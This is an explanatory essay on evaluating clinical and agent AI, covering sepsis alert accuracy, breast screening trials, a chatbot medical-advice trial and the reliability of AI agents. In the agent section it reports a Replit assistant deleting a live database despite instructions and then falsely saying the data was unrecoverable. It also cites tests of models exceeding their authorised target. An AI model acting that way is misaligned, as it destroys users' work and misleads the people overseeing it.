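In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from many small decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organisations still had version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one to the score that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

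| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

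Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Version 2 also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The thresholds show why one hospital can't use another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and its staff would not have learned this from the alerts they received. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

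The 60% sensitivity needs two qualifications. Wong and colleagues chose each threshold from the results they were analysing. This probably inflated the accuracy figures very little, because each site had more than a thousand sepsis cases, but a hospital that sets its threshold in advance may get a sensitivity well above or below 60%. The figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, so the alert caught about 42% of all cases there.

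A sepsis model's AUC can be high partly because many of the patients are easy to recognize as not having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded version 2's scores in the hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters, but about two thirds of these were emergency patients who went home, of whom only 0.3% had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. Doctors are more likely to need help with these patients than with those who went home.

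Accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined, since no single test can confirm it. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model against three official definitions. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of encounters under Sepsis-3, the definition used most in research. The rate was 1.2% under the definition used for American hospital quality reports, where the model's AUC was 0.94, and 2.0% under the one used for public health surveillance, where the AUC was 0.85.

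Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues used, counts a patient as a case only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the patient is counted as not having sepsis, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which may turn the patient into a recorded case and make the alert look right. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 arrived, which suggests this second effect was small.

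### One model, one set of patients and two scores

Version 2 produces 96 scores a day for each patient. Evaluators can turn these scores into an accuracy figure in more than one way, and their choice of method can affect the figure more than the difference between two models. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with data from 31,951 encounters at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The model ran silently, without local retraining, and a score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

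The first analysis scored the model per patient, the usual method in medical journals, which gives each hospital stay a single score. That score was the model's highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop sepsis, its highest during the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

They then scored it per prediction. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score over the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

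A patient's score might pass 25 on Monday, on Tuesday, and again on Wednesday, three hours before sepsis begins. A per-patient evaluation would count one true positive and no false alarms because it ignores everything before the final eight hours, even though nurses had answered two false alarms. It would also count only one false positive for a patient who set off five alerts but never developed sepsis.

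The per-patient method also uses information that nobody has at the time, because choosing which score to count requires knowing when sepsis will begin. Sensitivity is then measured over an eight-hour window and specificity over a whole stay, so an AUC that combines them doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, which left little time for false alarms. But for a patient who spends three weeks in hospital without sepsis, the method counts the highest of about 2,000 scores, so a false alarm is more likely.

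Scoring per prediction avoids choosing scores with hindsight, but it has its own faults. An alert twelve hours before sepsis begins counts as false, even if it would have been useful. One brief high score can count as an alert at two successive hourly checks, and a score that stays high all afternoon counts many times, so the 24 false alerts are not 24 separate interruptions. The method also leaves out sepsis that begins in the first two hours of a stay, because the first check covers only what happens afterwards.

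The figure of 0.62 is also unusually low. With broadly similar methods, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84. Both retrained the model on local patients, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The averaging may account for more of it. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, and so are high scores. This pattern can raise the AUC when researchers pool all hours, but not when they compare patients hour by hour, as at Tufts.

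Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off so that staff don't see it repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who will develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the pause then blocks a more timely one. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. Muting probably does less harm than an AUC of 0.53 implies, since a nurse who examined the patient after the first alert may still be keeping watch. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts should include muting in its local test.

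### When the alert is worth having

The six false alerts for every true one follow from the base rate. At Tufts the per-patient sensitivity was 62.0%, the specificity was 87.6% and 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis, so

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{0.62 \times 0.033}{0.62 \times 0.033 + 0.124 \times 0.967} \approx 0.146$$

With the unrounded base rate, the result is 14.5%. The model flagged about 650 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis and about 3,830 of the 30,902 without it.

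Whether this is good enough depends on the threshold probability of whoever receives the alert. The alert's net benefit is above zero only when

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{false positives}} > \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

This is the same as requiring the threshold probability $p_t$ to be below the positive predictive value. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 encounters at Tufts.

| Threshold probability | False alarms as bad as one missed case | Alert at a score of 25 | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
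|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 14.0 | −18.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.0 | −74.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −9.6 | −209.0 | 0 |

Staff with a threshold above 14.5% would do better to ignore the alert. Those with a threshold below about 1.5% would do better to check every patient, because the alert misses 38% of cases. Between these limits, the alert is useful. A nurse who only has to take a temperature and blood pressure might accept 19 needless checks to find one case, which is a threshold of 5%. A doctor deciding whether to start strong antibiotics on the alert alone may well have a threshold above 14.5%. Epic rightly argues that different staff need different thresholds, which implies that this alert should prompt staff to check the patient before they decide whether to treat.

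Even the nurse's case depends on the method of scoring. If each alert has to be worth the interruption, the relevant positive predictive value is per prediction, about 4%, and a nurse with a threshold of 5% should no longer want the alerts. Dutta and colleagues drew decision curves for version 2 and also found a net benefit only at low thresholds. The positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

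The calculation also assumes that staff have time to respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) notes that hospitals often set alert thresholds without considering how many alerts their staff can handle. At Tufts, the model would have flagged about 58 patients a day across three hospitals, of whom eight or nine had sepsis. If each took 15 minutes to check, staff would spend over 14 hours a day on them. Staff who receive so many false alarms may start ignoring alerts, which doctors call alert fatigue. If nurses ignored half of all alerts, true and false alike, the alert would prompt action in 31% of sepsis cases instead of 62%. A silent test can't measure this effect because nobody sees the alerts.

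### Whether patients do better

An accuracy study compares a model's output with a diagnosis. It doesn't measure what doctors do after an alert, whether they would have noticed the sepsis anyway, or whether earlier treatment changes the patient's outcome. The median warning time at Tufts was two hours. That could save a life if the doctor hadn't suspected sepsis, but it adds little if antibiotics have already been ordered. Unnecessary antibiotics also have side effects, so an alert with good accuracy figures could still do more harm than good.

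Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. It compared patients before and after a hospital switched on version 1's alerts, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. However, the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also find milder cases. If 15 of 100 sepsis patients die one year, and the next year the hospital records 50 more patients with mild sepsis who all recover, the death rate falls from 15% to 10% with the same number of deaths.

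## Randomised trials and AI in breast cancer screening

A randomised trial, like an A/B test, can separate the effect of a new method from other changes in the hospital, which a before-and-after study like the one of sepsis alerts can't do. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors with tasks such as reading images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, and researchers have run randomised trials in both. The best-known breast screening trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which involved about 106,000 Swedish women.

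### Why screening programmes ask for more than accuracy

In 1991 Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury described six levels at which a medical scan can prove its worth.

| Level | What researchers measure | Example in breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Quality of the image or output | The software can process the X-ray |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | The software flags most cancers |
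| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Changes in the doctor's judgement | A radiologist recalls a woman she would have cleared |
| 4. Treatment | Changes in what doctors do | A surgeon removes a smaller tumour |
| 5. Patient outcome | Longer or better lives | Fewer women die of breast cancer |
| 6. Society | Benefits compared with costs | The programme is worth its budget |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, and most of the sepsis studies stopped at level 2.

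Screening has to meet a further standard because it tests people who feel well. In 1968 J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner drew up ten criteria for the World Health Organization, and few of them concern the test itself. The disease should be an important problem with a recognisable early stage. Doctors should understand how it develops, have an accepted treatment and follow an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending.

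These demands are necessary for two reasons. First, screening can lengthen recorded survival without lengthening life. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 67 whatever her doctors do. If she finds a lump at 63, she survives four years after diagnosis, but if screening finds the tumour at 60, she survives seven. Second, screening can cause overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. She may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, and nobody can tell afterwards that she was overdiagnosed.

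### How the Swedish trial worked

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led from Lund University randomly assigned women at four sites to this double reading or to reading with AI support. Only 172 women declined to take part.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. A commercial program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI arm a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were told to look at the unmarked image before displaying the marks. For the 1% of examinations rated highest for risk, they were told to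 recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software failed to analyse 342 examinations. Those women got standard double reading, but the researchers still counted them in the AI arm. This was the right choice because a screening programme would have to cope with the same failures.

The trial also had a safety check after the first 80,000 women, when three quarters of all participants had already enrolled. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set the lowest acceptable detection rate at 3 cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000 and standard reading found 5.1. This was a weak safeguard, because the AI arm could have found about 40% fewer cancers than the standard arm and still passed.

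### Cancers found between screening rounds

If the radiologist and the software both overlook a tumour on a mammogram, nobody orders a biopsy, and the screening record shows no cancer. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Women usually discover these cancers by noticing symptoms, which doesn't depend on how anyone read the scan. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

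Some interval cancers are not reading errors, because the tumour was invisible on the earlier scan or grew quickly after it. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). The radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 cases and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Better reading can therefore prevent only some interval cancers, and a moderate improvement may change the total only slightly.

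Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines their results with the earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
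|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

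Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% less reading and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives.

### How much extra harm a trial tolerates

An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two groups, but failing to find one is poor evidence that none exists. In a trial with 1,000 women in each arm, researchers would expect fewer than two interval cancers per arm. Even if AI doubled the rate, they would almost certainly report no significant difference.

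In a non-inferiority trial, researchers avoid this by setting in advance how much worse the new method may be, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. The new method passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Lång and colleagues chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers, after weighing cancers against radiologists' workload. In the AI arm, a 20% increase would have meant about 112 interval cancers instead of the 93 expected under standard reading.

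The choice of margin is a value judgement, much like the ratio of harms behind a threshold probability. If interval cancers rose by exactly 20%, there would be one extra for about every 2,800 women screened, and radiologists would save about 2,600 readings for each extra cancer. In Britain, where about 2.1 million women are screened each year, the same increase would mean roughly 740 extra interval cancers a year at the Swedish rate. Some people would reject that trade-off, even with a shortage of radiologists.

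AI-supported reading narrowly passed the non-inferiority test. The ratio of its interval cancer rate to that of standard reading was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper end of the interval had to stay below 1.20. Two more interval cancers in the AI arm, with no change in the standard arm, would have pushed the upper end over that limit.

The AI arm had 11 fewer interval cancers, a result Lund University announced under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". With counts this small, a typical chance difference is about 13, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI arm also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the subtypes that tend to grow faster (43 against 59), but chance could plausibly explain these gaps too. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that Gommers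 and colleagues acknowledge the trial was too small to show superiority.

With 106,000 women, the trial was too small to confirm a fall in the interval cancer rate. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, researchers would need about 570,000 women in each arm.

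Even the non-inferiority test was hard to pass. Lång and colleagues planned for at least an 80% chance of success with 100,000 women, which seems to assume that AI would lower the rate. If the true rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both arms, a trial of this size would have had slightly less than a 25% chance of passing. Raising that to 80% would have taken about 270,000 women in each arm.

Non-inferiority margins also create a problem for software that changes often. If a screening programme compares each new version only with the one before and allows 20% more interval cancers each time, the rate could be 73% higher after three updates, even though every version passed its test. Comparing each version with the original double reading would prevent this, but would require keeping some women on the old method.

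### The extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, which is the clearest difference between the arms and is unlikely to be due to chance. The value of finding them depends on what would have happened if they had been missed. If all of them would have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI arm should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer.

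Doctors found 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the standard arm, counting both screening and interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of tumours, so most of the difference is probably tumours that went undetected in the standard arm throughout the follow-up. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, while others might never have caused any harm.

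The types of cancer detected give some indication of whether the extra detections are a benefit or overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI arm, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. They also found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began and carry a greater risk of overdiagnosis. About half of these were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. An expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

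The panel's view is plausible, but the evidence does not yet fully support it. A small tumour that has not spread could be a dangerous cancer caught early or a harmless one. Only 21 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were subtypes other than luminal A, which usually grows slowly. Another round of screening would help show whether AI mainly found cancers earlier or overdiagnosed them. Earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI arm next time, whereas overdiagnosis would not reduce that number.

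The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, should be interpreted with the same caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every overdiagnosed tumour raises it. If the AI arm had found only 262 cancers at screening, as the standard arm did, its 82 interval cancers would have given a sensitivity of about 76%, so most of the improvement came from the extra detections.

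### Where the Swedish result applies

The women in MASAI all lived in one part of Sweden, and their scans came from one make of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists who read the scans, 14 had more than five years' experience. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. A hospital with different equipment or less experienced staff can't assume it would get the same results, just as the accuracy of the same sepsis model varied widely between hospitals.

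The trial also tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and newer versions have since appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of these cancers would get two readers under MASAI's rules. But it gave the top score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, against 45.0% for the older version. The update may make the sorting safer, but these figures give no reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

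A radiologist looked at every scan in the trial, so the results support that division of work between people and software but give no direct evidence about software that clears women on its own. Support for that comes mostly from studies of old scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses one that used 30,724 Norwegian examinations. If radiologists read only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk, the amount of human reading could fall by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would be missed. A study of old scans can't measure how radiologists would behave under the new system. They might look harder at scans they know to be high-risk, or start to trust the score too much.

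MASAI has no results on deaths either, and a trial large enough to provide them may never be practical. British breast screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among the 2.1 million women screened. If AI increased that benefit by a tenth, there would be about 14 fewer deaths among 220,000 women, and the difference would take many years to appear. Researchers therefore use interval cancers as a substitute. This is reasonable because cancers that cause symptoms between screening rounds are usually more dangerous, but the size of any effect on survival remains unknown. The trial has also not yet shown whether the method is worth its cost, as the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

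Many Swedish regions have nonetheless begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. This is easier to defend than adopting an untested system, because AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' work without a detectable increase in harm. Regions that adopt it can also keep counting interval cancers.

### The English trial

On 23 November 2026, researchers launched a much larger trial in England called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. The NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to Zhang Jiawei's report for Xinhua (2026).

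The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The researchers will randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone who attends a centre on a given day will have their scans read the same way. On some days, two experts will read each scan, as they do now. On others, one expert will read each scan and AI will replace the second. On the rest, AI will sort the scans, sending low-risk ones to one expert and high-risk ones to two.

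EDITH can fill several gaps that MASAI left. It compares two ways of using AI, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would include five products. Each centre will use one randomly chosen product. With only about six centres per product, a difference between products could easily reflect differences between centres, so the researchers also plan to run the products on the same old scans. They will report results by age, ethnicity, breast density and social background.

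The main outcomes are the numbers of cancers found and women recalled. The researchers regard finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, and they will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They set this limit on recalls after consulting representatives of patients and the public. In an arm of 220,000 women, it would allow 440 extra recalls.

These outcomes do not address overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. The researchers plan to address it later by following the women for at least three years or through another screening round, counting interval cancers and the cancers found at the next screening. The trial has four times as many women per arm as MASAI, so its comparison of interval cancers should be about twice as precise, although randomising whole clinic days will reduce the gain somewhat. Women in England also wait three years between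 screenings, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. The first results will come before the follow-up data, and the NHS may face pressure to decide early.

### A trial of chatbots for medical advice

Language models raise a different problem, because the user has to describe the case and interpret the answer. In 2026 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested this with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then tried to name a relevant condition and choose the right response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual source of information.

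Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out important details, and they did not always include the right condition in their answer even when a model suggested it.

The trial could be much smaller than MASAI because errors were so common. Researchers need only about 375 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 35% to 45%. But the participants were not ill, and the researchers measured their answers to written cases, so the evidence reaches only the third of Fryback and Thornbury's levels. MASAI, by contrast, tested AI in a working screening programme and followed women for two years.

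The two trials also differ in how people used the AI. In MASAI, trained radiologists saw the whole image and followed fixed rules for using the AI's score. Bean's participants had to decide for themselves what to tell the chatbot and how far to believe it. The researchers also tried replacing participants with patients simulated by a language model, but this did not predict how badly real people would do. Today's models are much stronger than the three in the trial and may be better at asking for missing details. Higher scores on the written cases would be poor evidence of this improvement, since the older models already scored 94.9%.

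## Repeated and altered runs as a test of AI agents

In the Swedish and Oxford trials, a person decided what to do with the AI's output. An AI agent often acts without a person's decision, for example by issuing a refund or editing a database. In July 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered.

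Developers usually compare agents by their success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of grading the results. A deleted database and a badly formatted reply each count as one failure. The score usually comes from one attempt at each task, with one wording of the instructions and every tool working, so it shows little about how the agent would do on a second attempt or with a customer who phrases the request differently.

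*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit deletion as one of several cases in which agents seemed capable in internal tests and then failed in use. The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested agents by repeating the same tasks and deliberately changing the conditions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent makes *k* attempts at each of *T* tasks, and succeeds at task *t* with probability $p_t$ each time. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass^*k* is the average chance that every attempt succeeds:

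$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

The table compares two invented agents that both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on each task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| Attempts | A succeeds at least once | A succeeds every time | B succeeds at least once | B succeeds every time |
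|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | over 99.9999% | 43% | 90% | 90% |

Agent A is more useful for writing code that has to pass an automatic test, because a programmer can run it several times and keep a version that passes. Agent B is better for refunds, where every attempt takes effect. The airline can learn which requests Agent B gets wrong and send those to staff.

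Real agents fall between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit METR, describes an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model. On software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task where it varied, it would succeed eight times in a row on about 33% of all the tasks. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would do so on only 0.4%.

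METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has a 53% chance of completing all six without a failure.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when conditions are the same, and robustness is whether it keeps working when they change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how rarely it breaks rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

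The Princeton team used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. The team also tested five rewordings of each task, written by the language model GPT-4o. In other runs, they introduced faults such as failed logins with a probability of 20%, or changed date formats and the names of data fields.

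The main measure, outcome consistency, depends on the share of runs that succeeded on each task. If that share is $s_1$ for the first task and $s_T$ for the last, the score is

$$\frac{(2s_1-1)^2+\cdots+(2s_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps that the agent takes. If it looks up the booking and then checks the refund policy on one run, and reverses the order on the next, it gets full marks for using the same kinds of action but low marks for their order. They also compare costs between runs, because a company can't budget for an agent that uses 50 times as much computing on one request as on an identical one.

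One measure of robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.75. The ratio misses changes that cancel out. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 20 with the original wording and tasks 7 to 26 with the new one, it scores 1, even though the rewording changed the result of 12 tasks.

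To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was of having succeeded. If $c_i$ is that confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over *N* attempts is

$$P = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.91. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 10% of its tasks went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report discrimination, the AUC for how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. All these figures use confidence reported after the task is done. An agent deciding whether to abstain from a refund or a deletion needs a good estimate of its chance of success beforehand, which this test doesn't measure.

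The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score, based on a language model's reading of the full record of each run:

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because severe violations are a tail risk, which an average would hide. Suppose two agents score 0.8 on each of the other dimensions, but one never breaks a rule and the other commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. If safety made up a quarter of the total, their overall scores would be 0.85 and 0.8475.

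Treating safety as a separate requirement is better, but the safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. The score weights the worst violation only four times as heavily as the mildest, but deleting a customer database may do thousands of times as much harm as a small overcharge. A company would have to replace these weights with ones based on its own error costs.

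### Reliability rose less than accuracy

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024, to mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other explanations.

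Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Most models already coped well with faults and changed data formats. Many still struggled when the instructions were reworded, although the newest generally did somewhat better. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A recent agent's average confidence is thus closer to its real success rate, but the agent may be no better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

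Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton team's explanation is that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Another possible reason is that the consistency formula gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. A model that solves only 10% of tasks can't have an outcome consistency below 0.64, while one that solves 50% can score close to zero. Consistency may therefore fall as models improve from poor to middling, which could explain part of the flat trend. The formula can't explain the problems with rewording or discrimination, which the team measured in other ways.

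An agent that never did anything would be perfectly consistent, break no rules and be unaffected by faults, so reliability scores are useful only alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues intend them to be used this way.

### How much 26 tasks can establish

With 26 tasks and five runs of each, a model makes 130 normal runs on τ-bench. If none of them contained a violation, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the true violation rate at about 2.3%. That bound is too low because repeated runs of one task are not independent. If an agent that follows the rules on one run of a task always follows them on the other four, the 130 runs provide only 26 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 11%. For an airline with 10,000 requests a day, these bounds equal about 230 and 1,100 violations a day. Running the same tasks more often would not solve this, since only new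 tasks can reveal other kinds of request that the agent handles badly.

The same caution applies to other results of zero. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its deployed safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but the upper bound on Astra's true rate depends on how many independent cases OpenAI tested.

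Adding tasks to a benchmark helps only if the tasks are sound. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. This can happen when the correct response to a request is to refuse it and the grader checks only that the database is unchanged.

Simulated customers are another source of error. Caban describes a comparison between them and real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using τ-bench's shopping tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers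 of standard American English, a gap that would not show up in a test with only standard speakers.

The grader can also be wrong, and Caban notes that language models used as judges have made arithmetic mistakes. The Princeton study used a language model as the judge, and the most common violations it found were wrong charges and refunds, so some of these may be the judge's own errors. False flags distort the measured rate more when violations are rare, as with the infection alarm. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, the measured violation rate will be about 2.9%.

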